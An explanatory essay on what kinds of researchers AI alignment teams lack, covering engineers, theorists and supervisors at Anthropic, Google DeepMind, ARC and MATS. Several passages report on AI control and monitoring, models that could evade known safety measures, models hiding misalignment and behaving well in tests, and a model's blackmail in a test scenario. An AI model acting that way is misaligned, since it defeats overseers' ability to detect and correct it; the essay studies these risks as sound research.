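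Running experiments is unlikely to be enough by itself to make someone a hybrid. Interviewees repeatedly told yams and colleagues that a Connector's conceptual skills don't fully develop through study and experiments alone. Connectors also need to argue regularly with a wide range of well-informed people, partly because they are more prone than Iterators to get attached to their first ideas. These conversations are hard to arrange because the people worth arguing with are busy, and many work in communities that are hard for newcomers to enter. An Iterator who runs experiments for eight years without such contact may become an excellent specialist without becoming a hybrid.

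### Whether a mixed team can replace a hybrid

A team can combine skills that no single member has. One of the 2024 study's authors rated a mixed team of five Iterators, one Amplifier and one Connector above thirty Iterators. The author was replying to a reader who expected each additional person in the same line of research to contribute less, and agreed, adding that diverse teams have a multiplicative effect. If the claim is right, each member of the mixed team produces, on average, more than four times as much as each of the thirty Iterators. The claim is an experienced observer's judgement and isn't based on measurements.

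The mixed team may include a hybrid, though, since its Connector can probably run experiments. The comparison was also with thirty Iterators, not seven hybrids. Still, the claim suggests that one person who understands both sides may be enough for five who mostly work on one side. A team with no such person could gain a lot from hiring one and very little from hiring a second, much as extra hybrids eventually stopped helping in the earlier numerical example.

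People who do both theory and engineering are more productive than specialists only if they save more time by avoiding handovers than specialists save by being better at their own jobs. In an invented example, each project takes a theorist 10 days and an engineer 10 days, plus one day that both spend explaining things to each other. The theorist thinks about the next project while the engineer builds the current one, so together they finish one every 11 days. A hybrid is a little slower and takes 12 days for each half, or 24 days per project, so two hybrids working separately finish a project every 12 days on average, slightly behind the specialists.

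If misunderstandings lead the engineer to build the wrong experiment in more than one project in 12, the hybrids overtake the specialists in usable results, assuming the hybrids make no such mistakes themselves. If this happens in one project in four, the specialists need almost 15 days for each usable result. Experiments that test the wrong thing matter much more here than the time spent in meetings.

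The specialists also need a second project to work on while they wait for each other. In a new line of research there may be only one project, because nobody can choose the next experiment before seeing the last result. The pair would then finish a project every 21 days. One researcher who does both theory and engineering would take 24 days and cost one salary instead of two.

Hybrids should therefore do best when an idea is hard to explain in a written brief, changes with each result and needs only a modest amount of code. They should do worst on projects too large for one person. A hybrid who is only slightly slower than an engineer on a small project might be unable to work in a frontier lab's huge codebase.

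Theorists can also make handovers easier. Shah told 80,000 Hours about a talk called "How to theorize so empiricists will listen", with advice for outsiders who want AI companies to use their research. They should ask someone at a company whether the work would be useful before spending much time on it. They should then offer a solution or a way to measure the problem, and use the simplest method that works. It also helps to estimate how much computing power and delay a proposal would add, and how many teams would have to cooperate on it. A theorist who follows this advice has to know a fair amount about how the company builds and runs its models, but doesn't have to write its code.

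Shah pointed to work on AI control by Redwood Research, a non-profit, when asked which outside research had helped Google DeepMind most. AI control is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm even if they are trying to. Redwood distinguished between trusted models, which developers are confident won't work against them, and untrusted models, which might. DeepMind already planned to monitor its AI systems, but Redwood's concepts influenced how Shah thought about judging whether the monitoring would work.

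Conceptual work can evidently pass from one organisation to another and still be useful. But Redwood's first paper on AI control also showed how to evaluate the safety and usefulness of several control methods, and MATS counts Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers behind the work, as a Connector. The people who handed over the idea had already made it testable by others. By the time of the interview, DeepMind's security team was hiring engineers to implement AI control.

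## The case for strong engineers

Someone has to turn even a well-tested idea into working software. Since 2021, several people at frontier labs have said that this step slows alignment work, because their teams have more good ideas than they can build. If they are right, a team should hire excellent engineers, whether or not those engineers know any theory.

### Anthropic's shortage in 2021

In November 2021, Andy Jones wrote in *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* that Anthropic would always like more researchers, but that a shortage of great engineers was limiting its safety work. Several other safety organisations had told Jones the same. A member of the safety team at Cohere, another AI company, agreed in the comments that this shortage was one of its major bottlenecks.

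The shortage of engineers began after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. Until then, people who worried about advanced AI could mostly only predict what might go wrong. GPT-3 was capable enough that some of the same problems might already appear in it, so researchers could start running experiments. The experiments needed huge custom codebases, years before coding agents could help write them, and few people in AI safety had learned to manage software on that scale. An extra engineer was valuable partly because the field had so few, so the argument may not hold for a lab that has since hired hundreds.

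Jones suggested that engineers ask themselves whether, with a few weeks' work, they could add a feature to a major machine-learning library such as PyTorch or fix a serious bug in one. Anyone who could do that could probably contribute to Anthropic's private code as well, because the daily work was very similar. All of Anthropic's engineers at the time had been great software engineers before they came to AI safety. The only firm requirements were to be a great software engineer and to be easy to get on with. Experience with distributed systems helped, as did having thought a lot about AI safety, but several of the engineers had only one of the extra qualities Jones listed, or none.

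The second half of the test was to give a thoughtful answer about AI and the future. But when a commenter asked whether Anthropic would want a great engineer who was sceptical about the alignment problem, the answer was yes, though such an engineer might not want to work there.

Jones also thought the distinction between researchers and engineers was disappearing at every industrial lab they knew. The GPT-3 paper's first two authors were engineers. Some of Anthropic's purest engineers had spent weeks studying how models improved during training and testing changes to the models' design, while one of its purest researchers had spent a week rewriting a protocol that lets programs call one another over a network.

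Supporters of hybrid researchers can also cite these anecdotes. But Jones's engineers had learned to do research on the job, so a lab that wanted more people like them would still recruit engineers. They also seem to have learned mostly practical machine learning, rather than how to reason about what future systems might do.

Some of the shortage may have come from engineers applying for the wrong jobs. Jones thought that many expected engineering jobs to mean tidying up other people's prototypes, so they applied for research posts, where employers judged them on their weaker skills. One commenter who had just been rejected for a research post at Anthropic took this as the explanation.

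### Scaling up interpretability

The member of Anthropic's interpretability team who named a manager as the team's most important hire in 2024 also thought MATS had undersold research engineers. A project the team published in May 2024 helps explain why.

A language model represents each piece of text internally as a long list of numbers, called its activations. Researchers can't interpret these numbers one by one, because most of them play a part in many unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network meant to undo this. It rewrites the activations as a sum of a few "features" from a very large set, and ideally each feature corresponds to one concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge.

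If x is the list of activations, the first layer of the autoencoder calculates how strongly each feature is present, f₁(x), f₂(x) and so on. Each feature has a direction, W₁, W₂ and so on, and the second layer adds up these directions in proportion to the strengths, plus a constant, to produce a reconstruction x̂. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible, on average:

|x − x̂|² + λ × (f₁(x)·|W₁| + f₂(x)·|W₂| + …)

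The first term is large when the reconstruction is poor. The second is large when many features are active at once, and λ sets the balance between the two.

Strad's *4 lessons from anthropic on scaling interpretability* summarises a recorded discussion in which members of Anthropic's interpretability team described the mathematics of autoencoders as fairly simple. They found it much harder to run the method across many chips. Their earlier autoencoders, for small models, had fit on a single chip.

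In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. Eight months earlier, the team had shown only that the method worked on a tiny one-layer model. Nobody knew whether engineering problems or some deeper difference in how large models operate would stop it from working on a commercial one.

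Anthropic hasn't published the length of Sonnet's lists of activations. If each list contained 4,000 numbers, the largest autoencoder would need about 268 billion adjustable weights (2 × 33.5 million × 4,000). At two bytes each, the weights would fill nearly 540 gigabytes, more than six times the memory of an 80-gigabyte chip. Adly Templeton wrote the code that split the autoencoder across several chips.

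The team also had to shuffle the training data, because otherwise the autoencoder could learn patterns from the data's order. Shuffling a small dataset is easy, but the team had petabytes (millions of gigabytes) of activations. Strad reports that shuffling took up a growing share of each experiment's time until the team stopped to redesign it. Team members said researchers there need to be able to tell which code they will throw away after one result and which they will use for years.

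Other engineers on the project built a system to launch and track many interdependent computing jobs, and a way to display millions of features. Jones, who had been making the case for engineers for over two years, extended the software for recording and changing a model's activations while it ran, which let researchers test whether a feature affected the model's behavior. For example, when a user told Sonnet to forget a word, it normally claimed it had, although a model of this kind can't. When the researchers turned up a feature associated with internal conflict to twice its usual maximum, Sonnet gave the word and explained that it couldn't forget. Running that test on a commercial model required all this software, even though someone could think of the test in a few minutes.

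The project needed research as well as infrastructure. According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the most important improvement in training was a change to the formula. The team had previously fixed the length of every direction, |W|, at 1. It now let the lengths vary but included them in the second term, so that training couldn't shrink that term just by making the strengths smaller and the directions longer. Trenton Bricken proposed the idea, and Templeton and Tom Conerly, who had built much of the infrastructure, confirmed that it helped. The people who made the project work were evidently engineers who could also do machine-learning research, and Strad reports that the team valued this breadth over great skill in one narrow area.

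Anthropic has nevertheless called engineering the main obstacle in this field more than once. In an early version of its *Research Engineer, Interpretability* advertisement, written after the one-layer model result, the company said that superposition had gone from an open research question to "primarily an engineering challenge". In a later version, it wrote that engineering and infrastructure had "become a bottleneck" as the research matured. By then the company was using interpretability in safety audits of its frontier models, and those audits had deadlines. It wanted people with at least five years of experience building software and didn't require research experience.

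This is about as direct a statement as any employer has made, but companies write job advertisements partly to convince applicants that the job matters. It also describes one unusual team. In April 2024, Anthropic estimated that there were perhaps 50 full-time posts in this kind of interpretability worldwide, and its own team had 17 people. A shortage on that team could easily look like a shortage across the field, even if smaller groups working on smaller models had all the engineers they needed.

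### Obvious improvements at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's safety team prioritized engineers when recruiting in February 2025, but expected a more even split with scientists later in the year. Shah estimated that adding people would be about ten times as useful as the same percentage increase in computing power. For a hypothetical team of 40, four more people would be about ten times as useful as 10% more computing power. The estimate covered only increases of up to 25%. Shah thought an additional person could even do harm if the team grew by more than that in a short time.

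The estimate doesn't distinguish engineers from theorists or include what each costs. But Shah said that computing power wasn't limiting any of the team's projects, so any backlog of experiments there probably came from a lack of people.

Shah thought execution was valuable because a lot of simple or obvious work could make AI much safer if someone saw that it was needed and did it well. Shah called these projects "roofshots", in contrast to moonshots, and expected a steady run of them to achieve more than a breakthrough would, in less time.

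Some roofshots weren't routine, such as the team's work on debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides of a question to help a person judge the answer. One goal for 2025 was to show that some form of debate could beat strong alternatives on a realistic and difficult task, which surely needs both research skill and good execution. Another was to have safety measures based on a model's internal workings ready to use, even if their only advantage over existing ones was being faster or cheaper. An engineer who knew little about theory could contribute a lot to this second goal.

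Engineers can also make everyone else faster. Shah acknowledged that experiments at Google DeepMind took longer than they had during Shah's doctorate, and that software libraries broke more often, mainly because the work used much more computing power. A small group of engineers maintained the safety team's research software. If one of them made 30 colleagues 5% faster, that would add as much as one and a half new hires. yams and colleagues made a similar point about frontier labs, where employees keep building on one another's code, so good code stays useful for years.

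In December 2025, Shah told Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that the team had plenty of ideas and knew what it needed to do, but found it harder to get the work into Gemini, Google's main AI model, so Shah found implementers the hardest people to hire. The need for them had grown over the previous year or two, which in practice meant more software engineering relative to machine-learning research.

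This is difficult because Google has to produce a single set of model weights and run it through a single system. With those weights, the model has to follow instructions, handle safety well and work in many languages, and the design has to let it answer quickly. Shah thought there were probably about 100 such requirements. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests also changes whatever else the affected weights do. The model might get worse at Hindi, for example, and nobody would know until they tested its Hindi.

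Even small risks add up across so many requirements. If a safety change has an independent 2% chance of violating each of 100 requirements, the chance that it violates at least one is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Someone then has to find the problem, adjust the change and test everything again.

A filter outside the model, which blocks certain prompts or answers, is much easier to update because it doesn't change the weights. If a filter could affect only five of the requirements, it would have about a 10% chance of breaking one. But filters can't fix everything, and Shah said that the company could make only a few of the many possible safety improvements at a time.

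More engineers might not remove this limit. If everyone's changes have to go into the same model, doubling the number of engineers could also double the number of changes that interfere with one another. Conceptual skill also still matters. Shah pointed out that people who implement safety measures need good tests of whether they work, and have to avoid tuning a measure until it does well only on the test.

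The job also differs from the one Jones described. Someone who can split a training run across hundreds of chips may have little patience for checking a small change against everything else a product has to do. MATS's late-2025 report similarly separated researchers from implementers, so a lab that says it needs engineers could mean either sort.

### Whether labs are short of engineers

Halberstadt (2026), in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, argued that plenty of incredibly talented engineers wanted to work at Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Halberstadt was responding to people who think engineers should refuse to do alignment work at frontier labs because it mainly helps the labs release models sooner. Halberstadt replied that refusing wouldn't slow the labs down, because the job would go to someone just as good who didn't care about existential risk, the risk that AI destroys humanity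 or its future.

Halberstadt expected a replacement engineer to focus on getting the current model released, even if the work was no use for more advanced ones. If so, the scarce people are engineers who care about the dangers. That concern could make a real difference at Google DeepMind, where in early 2025 most members of the safety team chose their own projects, as long as they could convince Shah of the value and find enough collaborators. It would matter less for an engineer whose manager had asked for a particular filter.

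Employers' stated preferences give this view some support. Anthropic was willing to consider a sceptic in 2021, but by 2026 Farquhar and Shah listed commitment to the mission among the qualities they especially wanted. Smaller organisations also told BlueDot they struggled to find people who cared deeply about the risks.

A commenter disagreed with Halberstadt about the supply of engineers, though neither offered figures. The commenter had the impression that alignment jobs at top companies sometimes stayed empty for lack of strong candidates, or went to people who were meaningfully worse than others in the same role. They based this partly on knowing many people in these jobs who had obvious flaws, such as being unreliable or going through periods of very low productivity. A lab with many excellent applicants presumably wouldn't put up with this. Halberstadt accepted that the commenter might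 be right, but thought it mattered only to readers who had reason to believe they would be much better than the next candidate.

They may both be right, because an engineer can be easy to replace on a team that badly needs more engineers. Suppose a lab has one vacancy, and the best two applicants would produce 100 and 97 units of work a year. The better applicant adds only 3 units by taking the job, since the lab would otherwise hire the other one. But if the lab opened a second post, it would gain another 97 units. Engineers would be the bottleneck on this team, but training more of them wouldn't help until the lab had the money or permission to hire them.

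Google DeepMind may have been in roughly this position in 2025. In February, Shah's team considered people its scarcest resource but thought it probably wouldn't hold another public hiring round that year. In December, it was hiring less than Anthropic or OpenAI.

Employers can also create a shortage through the conditions they set. Anthropic required people to work in person in 2021, and several engineers replied to Jones that they couldn't apply because of where they lived. One was raising a child and could only work part-time from home. A self-taught programmer complained that people in the field had been calling AI risk an emergency for years while implying that nobody could help unless they were in the top 1% of programmers and could live in the San Francisco Bay Area.

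### Backlogs and the value of the next experiment

A backlog shows that a team thinks of experiments faster than it can run them, but not that the experiments are worth running. Suppose a team thinks of 12 experiments a month and has the staff to run 10. After a year, 24 experiments would be waiting even if every idea were poor, and the team's manager would tell any interviewer that it needs more engineers. But if the team runs the most promising experiments first, another engineer would run the two it considered least promising each month.

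Defenders of engineering can reply that a team often can't tell which ideas are poor until it tries them. This was true of sparse autoencoders. People could have argued for years about whether the method would work on a commercial model, but the interpretability team settled much of the question by building an autoencoder for one. Fast experiments also help researchers develop better judgement about what to try next.

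The same project shows where engineering stops helping. About 65% of the features in the largest autoencoder were "dead", meaning they didn't respond to anything in a sample of 10 million tokens, compared with about 35% in the middle-sized one. The largest therefore had eight times as many features, but only a little over four times as many that responded. Templeton and colleagues expected that better training could reduce this waste, and more engineers could presumably have achieved this sooner.

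Strong engineers could not have solved the problem of telling a good set of features from a bad one. The quantity that training minimized was only a stand-in for what the team wanted, which was features that people could understand and that reflected how the model worked. An engineer can lower such a quantity very efficiently without knowing whether it is the right one to lower. Templeton and colleagues counted this problem among the fundamental challenges that would need new research. The month before, Anthropic had said that its improvements to the training method were explicitly aimed at lowering this quantity and didn't address the fact that it wasn't the real goal.

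The team compared its features with a simpler steering method, which used directions calculated from one or two examples. In five of seven cases, only the features steered the model usefully, and in the other two, both methods did about equally well. But the team had chosen cases in which its features already worked, and it noted that the simpler method might do as well or better with more examples.

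An outside critic who had made ten predictions about the paper responded to it in *EIS XIII* (2024) on the day it came out. The critic called the experiments brilliant but thought the paper fell short of expectations, and was starting to worry that Anthropic's interpretability research did more to make the company look safe than to make its models safe. Better engineering would not have answered this criticism, which was about the purpose of the experiments.

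Shah's roofshots partly avoid the problem, since a team doesn't need to argue at length about whether to do obviously useful work. But opinions about what is obviously useful can change quickly. Shah told Wiblin that two or three years earlier, people had quite liked the idea of adding alignment research to pretraining data so that models could later help more with that research. By December 2025, the prevailing opinion was close to the opposite. Reading about malicious AIs might make a model more likely to act like one, and a misaligned model that knew the planned safety measures in detail could evade them more easily. A team with excellent engineers could have put the first idea into practice sooner, and would then have had to undo it.

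## The case for people who can choose the right problems

A team with excellent engineers can carry out a mistaken idea quickly and well. Some researchers worry that much of the field is doing something like this by refining methods that may work on today's models but fail on far more capable ones. If so, adding people to work on those methods helps little. Alignment lacks people who can tell in advance which methods will fail and find something to replace them. This requires research taste in choosing the problem a team should spend years on, which is a larger decision than choosing next week's experiment.

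### Christiano's return to theory

In 2026 Paul Christiano, whom MATS counts as a Connector, returned as executive director to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit known for theoretical work. He estimated a 20 to 30% chance that existing alignment and control methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and thought the safety community undervalued preparing for that case.

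According to Christiano, most current research falls into three groups. Some researchers study how training shapes a model's behaviour in new situations, so that they can adjust the training. This could fail if very capable models learn to do whatever training rewards, however developers arrange the details. Others build monitoring and controls to stop takeover attempts, but these stop helping once people can't recognise a malicious act even when someone points it out. The rest look for signs of misalignment, but finding misalignment is of limited use if nobody knows how to fix it.

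Christiano also expects these methods to fail together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the field has five methods and each has a 25% chance of failing. If the failures were independent, the chance that all five fail would be about 0.1%. If all five depend on the same fact about how capable models generalise, that chance is 25%, and hiring a team to develop a sixth method of the same sort doesn't reduce it.

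If researchers wait until the methods fail, Christiano thinks that current work would buy them months or years, not decades, and that even dramatic evidence of danger probably wouldn't delay uncontrollable AI by four years. Immediate threats would take up most people's attention during that time, and AI systems might still produce conceptual research that only looked good. The failure also might not teach anyone much, because a model that tries to hack into another company to earn a reward and a model that tries to take over a government could be doing the same thing at different levels of ability.

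ARC's own approach is to explain how neural networks produce their behaviour. Anyone can measure how many random mathematics problems GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, solves, but nobody can yet predict the score by analysing the model's workings. ARC wants a method that finds such explanations automatically. With one, researchers might discover that a model answers truthfully only when it detects signs that it is in training, and could then train it differently. The plan works only if good explanations exist, which Christiano thinks very likely, and if finding them isn't much harder than training the network, which he thinks less likely than not.

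Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete. Counting some smaller benefits, he estimates that ARC's work over the next few years might cut the risk of an AI takeover from 20% to 19.6%.

That is a cut of 0.4 percentage points, or 2% of the original risk. Christiano didn't publish the intermediate steps, but invented values can show how a 10% chance of success shrinks to a 2% reduction. Say that success would halve the risk, and that 40% of ARC's chance of success depends on doing the work now:

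0.10 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.02

Cutting a 20% risk of takeover by 2% lowers it by 0.4 percentage points, which means one takeover avoided in every 250 possible futures. This would be a remarkable result for a small organisation. But the estimate is proportional to ARC's assumed 10% chance of success, so someone who put that chance at 1% would expect a cut of only 0.04 points. The 10% is the judgement of a very experienced researcher who had just chosen to lead the project, and outsiders have little to check it against. They may get some evidence soon, because Christiano thinks that if the approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

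### Where another researcher would add most

The estimate is for ARC as a whole and doesn't give the value of ARC's next recruit. It also doesn't show that the next person to enter the field should look for new methods. In the other 70 to 80% of cases, existing methods could still work, and Christiano sees a very good chance that developers would apply them badly. People who improve those methods would reduce the risk in those cases. The odds alone favor having the next researcher work on existing methods by about three to one.

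The case for new approaches therefore depends on how few people are working on them. Suppose 900 people work on existing methods and 30 on possible replacements, and that each doubling of either group adds the same amount of progress. The value of one more person is then proportional to the chance that the work will matter, divided by the number of people already doing it. This is 0.75 / 900, or about 0.0008, for existing methods and 0.25 / 30, or about 0.008, for replacements, ten times as much. These numbers are invented too, and the advantage would vanish if progress on replacements were ten times harder, as it may well be.

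Christiano thinks the large majority of alignment work should still build scientific understanding of AI systems, with only a bit of effort going to the most promising fundamentally new methods. Christiano also thought that a 2016 essay of their own, which argued for working on AI built with familiar techniques, had given too little weight to such understanding.

So the field might need only a few dozen people to look for replacements but many hundreds to run experiments, which is consistent with employers' low demand for Connectors.

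### Hard problems within reach of experiments

Choosing the right problem doesn't have to lead to theory. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, argued in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that current models are pretty well aligned, but that researchers have so far met only the easy versions of the problem. Models that misbehave tend to write down their bad reasoning and fall for invented scenarios. The blackmail described at the start, which Anthropic later trained away, fits this pattern. Hubinger expects more capable models to hide misalignment better.

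Hubinger was most worried about training models on long tasks in the real world, such as running a business. Gathering resources and influence helps with such tasks, so training could produce a system that pursues its own long-term goals and behaves well in tests to keep them. In early 2024 Hubinger estimated a 20 to 25% chance that this would be catastrophic. Nearly two years later, developers had done so little training of this kind that Hubinger thought the field had hardly encountered the problem.

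A team that waits for faults to appear in its products wouldn't work on this one yet. Hubinger proposed studying it with model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a suspected fault so they can test ways to find and remove it. An Iterator could run most of these experiments, but might not choose, without help, to study a fault that no product has shown over one that customers are complaining about.

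Shah, by contrast, prefers a steady run of roofshots, which means choosing work that is already clearly useful. The two approaches conflict less than they seem to if a team is large enough for both, but on a team of six someone has to choose between them.

### Searching under the streetlight

The same disagreement surfaced in 2024 in the LessWrong comments on the study by yams and colleagues. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, the critic who compared work on today's models to searching under a streetlight, joined the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2017 and worked on the foundations of rational agency, according to the Foresight Institute's profile. Benson-Tilsen granted that experimental work is more tractable than theory and gets more feedback and money, but thought newcomers chose it for those advantages rather than because it addressed the core difficulties. Benson-Tilsen argued that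 the field should pay capable newcomers to attack those difficulties independently, even if existing research lost funding.

A commenter named Bloom partly agreed, but thought interpretability researchers could pick questions closer to the hard part of the problem. Benson-Tilsen answered that in practice these researchers look inside models for things they already understand, even though a dangerous system might think in ways nobody has a concept for.

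The most developed reply came from a pseudonymous commenter, sname, who argued that perhaps 100 to 1,000 people in the world worked on interpretability as their main job, so a question might be neglected only because nobody had got to it yet. sname also doubted that anyone could identify the hard part from a distance, any more than a climber can before reaching base camp. The most useful research, in sname's view, would probably start when someone tried something extremely simple, got an unexpected result and investigated it, rather than with whatever looked most promising beforehand. As an example of work that led to later advances, sname pointed to dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders. It began as a way of describing a model's internals, and Anthropic later used it to make a version of Claude that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge.

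Benson-Tilsen and Christiano disagreed most about whether today's language models resemble the systems that will be dangerous. Benson-Tilsen didn't consider the models minds, and said research on them would be much more relevant if they were. On that view, researchers learn little about what matters from surprising results in language models. Christiano expects AI to change less between now and when it becomes broadly superhuman than it did in the past ten years. One can therefore agree with sname that current models are the right thing to study and still think the field has too few new approaches.

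Following up surprising results also takes judgement. Leo Gao, an alignment researcher, warned in *leogao's shortform* that a shocking result in one's own experiment is 80% likely to be a bug. A team with ten surprising results should expect about two to be real, and it needs good engineers to find out which. Someone must still decide whether either deserves six months of work. sname's approach postpones the choice of direction until after an experiment, when there is more evidence, but someone still has to make it.

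In December 2024, John Wentworth, another theorist, extended the charge to most of the field in *The Field of AI Alignment*. One of his examples suggests how such a bias could arise even if everyone is honest and able. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows. She correctly concludes that she can't make progress on it, and leaves to work on governance. Bob spends the same months on debate between AI systems, gets some small results, and stays. If this happens often, the people who understand the hard problems leave without publishing anything, and those who remain train the newcomers.

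One reader replied that nobody had ruled out progress on either problem, and that people often give up at the first apparent hurdle. In that case, Alice stopped too early and didn't have better judgement than Bob.

Another commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* agreed that much work on current systems was streetlighting, but compared dismissing it wholesale to an old mistake about neural networks. For years, some language and vision researchers saw these networks as shallow pattern matching that made no progress towards real intelligence. Papers that later proved central, including one on how performance improves with scale, were little noticed at first. The commenter thought interpretability might be in a similar position. Wentworth largely agreed about interpretability, and said it would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the field had ten times as long as it seemed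 to have.

The history of neural networks should make anyone cautious about dismissing a whole line of research. It should also worry employers who want to hire for good judgement, because it suggests that experts can overlook the right direction even when they already know about it.

### Recognising good judgement

People who agree that the field needs researchers who are better at choosing problems disagree about what to look for. One commenter on Wentworth's post stressed originality and a willingness to stay confused for years, as Einstein did for about a decade before reaching a theory. Wentworth put more weight on broad technical knowledge, because people usually make their first progress on a hard problem by borrowing a tool from another subject, so he favoured recruiting physicists. An organiser who had selected mainly for raw intellect, and had invited International Mathematical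 Olympiad medallists, replied that the field had more or less tried this and it hadn't worked, though all three were generalising from a handful of cases.

A few of the people yams and colleagues interviewed believed that measures of general intelligence or scores on a programming test would identify strong conceptual thinkers. Most trusted only long conversations with several experts. One said that if MATS wanted such people, it should interview every applicant who passed a first screening, because tests and written questions would find them less efficiently.

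A single conversation with an expert isn't enough to identify applicants with excellent judgement. Suppose 5 of 100 applicants have it, and the expert approves 80% of these and 20% of the others. The expert approves 4 excellent applicants and 19 others, so more than four in five hires from this list will be mistakes. If three experts judge independently and the team considers only applicants whom all three approve, about 77% of those remaining will be excellent, but the team will have turned away almost half of the excellent applicants.

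The improvement depends on the experts making different mistakes. If all three learned the subject from the same people, they may like the same plausible but mistaken ideas and reject the same odd but correct one, and then talking to all three is little better than talking to one. Benson-Tilsen's complaint applies here too, because a field that has been working on the wrong problems will tend to approve of people who want to work on them.

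Watching someone work takes longer and still leaves doubt, even after a three-month fellowship of the kind employers complained about to MATS. A fellow may have time for only one project, on a topic a mentor helped choose, so a good result could reflect the mentor's taste. A poor result isn't conclusive either, because a good idea can need many attempts before it works, as Gao notes.

Some employers wanted to observe candidates for longer. Others proposed four-week trials, which would let them see four or five times as many candidates but would reduce research output. A trial that short can show whether a person fits into a team, but it seems unlikely to show whether they would choose a good problem for that team to spend two years on. A third suggestion was for mentors to fill in a standard assessment of each fellow, covering qualities such as research taste and independence, because employers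 learned almost nothing from professors' general praise.

Past forecasts might be easier evidence to gather. Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2023 that simply enlarging models trained to predict text was unlikely to produce catastrophic misalignment, and in early 2024 Hubinger put the chance at 5 to 10%. By late 2025, after models had grown a great deal without the problem appearing, Hubinger had lowered the figure to between 1 and 5%. An employer could ask candidates for similar forecasts, with reasons, and reread them later. However, this works only for questions that have since been settled. As yams and colleagues observed, many Connectors build accounts of AI risk that no experiment can yet confirm or correct, particularly when they start from ideas about superintelligence.

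### A surplus of ideas

The main objection to this argument is that employers keep turning away people who offer to set a direction, which seems odd if people who can do so are so scarce. The interviewee who complained to yams and colleagues about "idea guys" without very good ideas raised this objection.

Part of the answer is that proposing a research direction and choosing a good one are different abilities. In the example of 100 applicants, only five are excellent, so a field with room for ten such people would be five short and still have 95 applicants it couldn't use. Employers would be right to report too many people with big ideas, and Christiano could also be right that promising alternatives to current methods were neglected.

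A lack of feedback can make the surplus worse. Several people in these discussions pointed out that long chains of abstract reasoning go wrong unless they are regularly checked against reality, and yams and colleagues found that Connectors who cling to a theory without making it intelligible to others can fall into a pattern of rejection. Outsiders have difficulty telling such a person from one whose good idea will take ten years to be proven. Funders have the same difficulty, and one commenter on Wentworth's post who wanted more of this research admitted to having no solution.

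The people most committed to the search also haven't found a reliable way to produce more people who could succeed. In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, Benson-Tilsen looked back on about a decade of work on the hard problem and thought that no one was remotely close to knowing how to find a solution. Benson-Tilsen had also mentored several people attempting it, but described the success of that mentoring as unknown. Benson-Tilsen has since turned to research on increasing human intelligence, and suggested that ten geniuses in a basement could in principle solve alignment. Someone with that view presumably thinks that hiring better from the present pool won't be enough.

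Training programmes may therefore achieve very little by attracting more would-be Connectors. If the experts who can judge them have time to assess only 20 people properly each year, and 5% of applicants are excellent, they will find one excellent person a year on average, whether 100 people apply or 200. To find more, the programmes would need more of the experts' time or a better way of choosing whom the experts assess.

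## The case for people who can supervise others

The experts who can recognise a good researcher are usually the ones who would have to train one. Some people in the field conclude that the shortage is of researchers senior enough to direct others, rather than of hybrids, engineers or thinkers in particular. A good supervisor lets a team get useful work from any of these specialists, instead of only from people who already know what to do.

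### How a shortage of senior people sustains itself

As MATS found in late 2025, senior researchers can guide only a few juniors well, so organisations hire people who need little guidance. Extra money doesn't remove this limit, because an organisation that grows too quickly can overwhelm its senior people. Organisations need recruits who can set a research agenda and contribute at once, which few juniors can do. A further inference is that juniors who don't get these jobs also miss the years of supervised work that would make them senior, so a few years later the organisations face the same shortage.

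Each employer has reason to hire senior researchers rather than train junior ones. Training a junior takes a senior researcher's time away from this year's research, and the junior may then leave for another employer. Hiring a senior person from elsewhere solves the problem for one organisation but adds nobody to the field.

The loss compounds over time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a field has 400 senior researchers, each of whom could train three juniors every three years, and that half of those juniors then become able to train others. If employers fill every training place, the field has 1,000 senior researchers after three years and 2,500 after six. If they fill only a quarter of the places, it has 550 after three years and about 760 after six.

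Junior researchers can get some experience of supervising others without a permanent job. Many MATS fellows have mentored people at AI Safety Camp or SPAR, two programmes that train newcomers, during their fellowship or soon after. Ryan Kidd of MATS told Jacob Haimes, host of the podcast *Into AI Safety*, that MATS picks the applicants it can turn into research leads fastest, rather than those it could improve most.

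It is hard to predict which juniors will be worth training. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) cites one senior researcher's ratings of 60 juniors on a ten-point scale. The average hardly changed between the first rating and a later one, but individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.37 points. The researcher had first rated the two strongest performers "somewhat above average" and "below average". An employer that hired only juniors who already looked independent might well have rejected both.

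### Thousands of fellows

In late April 2026, Weronika Zurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* collected what was publicly known about the supply of researchers. Many research fellowships accepted fewer than 3% of applicants, yet 2,000 to 2,500 fellows were expected to finish in 2026.

The acceptance rate came from Zurek's own research, which was still unpublished. The number of fellows had appeared earlier that month in *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers*, a post by Kairos and Constellation. They took it from a separate analysis that extrapolated from data up to late 2024 and used some private information, so outsiders can't check it either. The count covers about 20 programmes, including several on policy. It may include some people twice, because the post describes a usual route into research that passes through both SPAR and MATS.

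The field can accept more than 3% of the people who want to join even if each programme accepts only 3% of its applications, because one person can apply to several programmes. If every programme were that selective, 2,250 fellows would imply 75,000 applications. If each person applied to five programmes, there would be 15,000 applicants, and 15% of them would get a place. Some programmes are also less selective. Kidd put the acceptance rate at MATS at about 7%.

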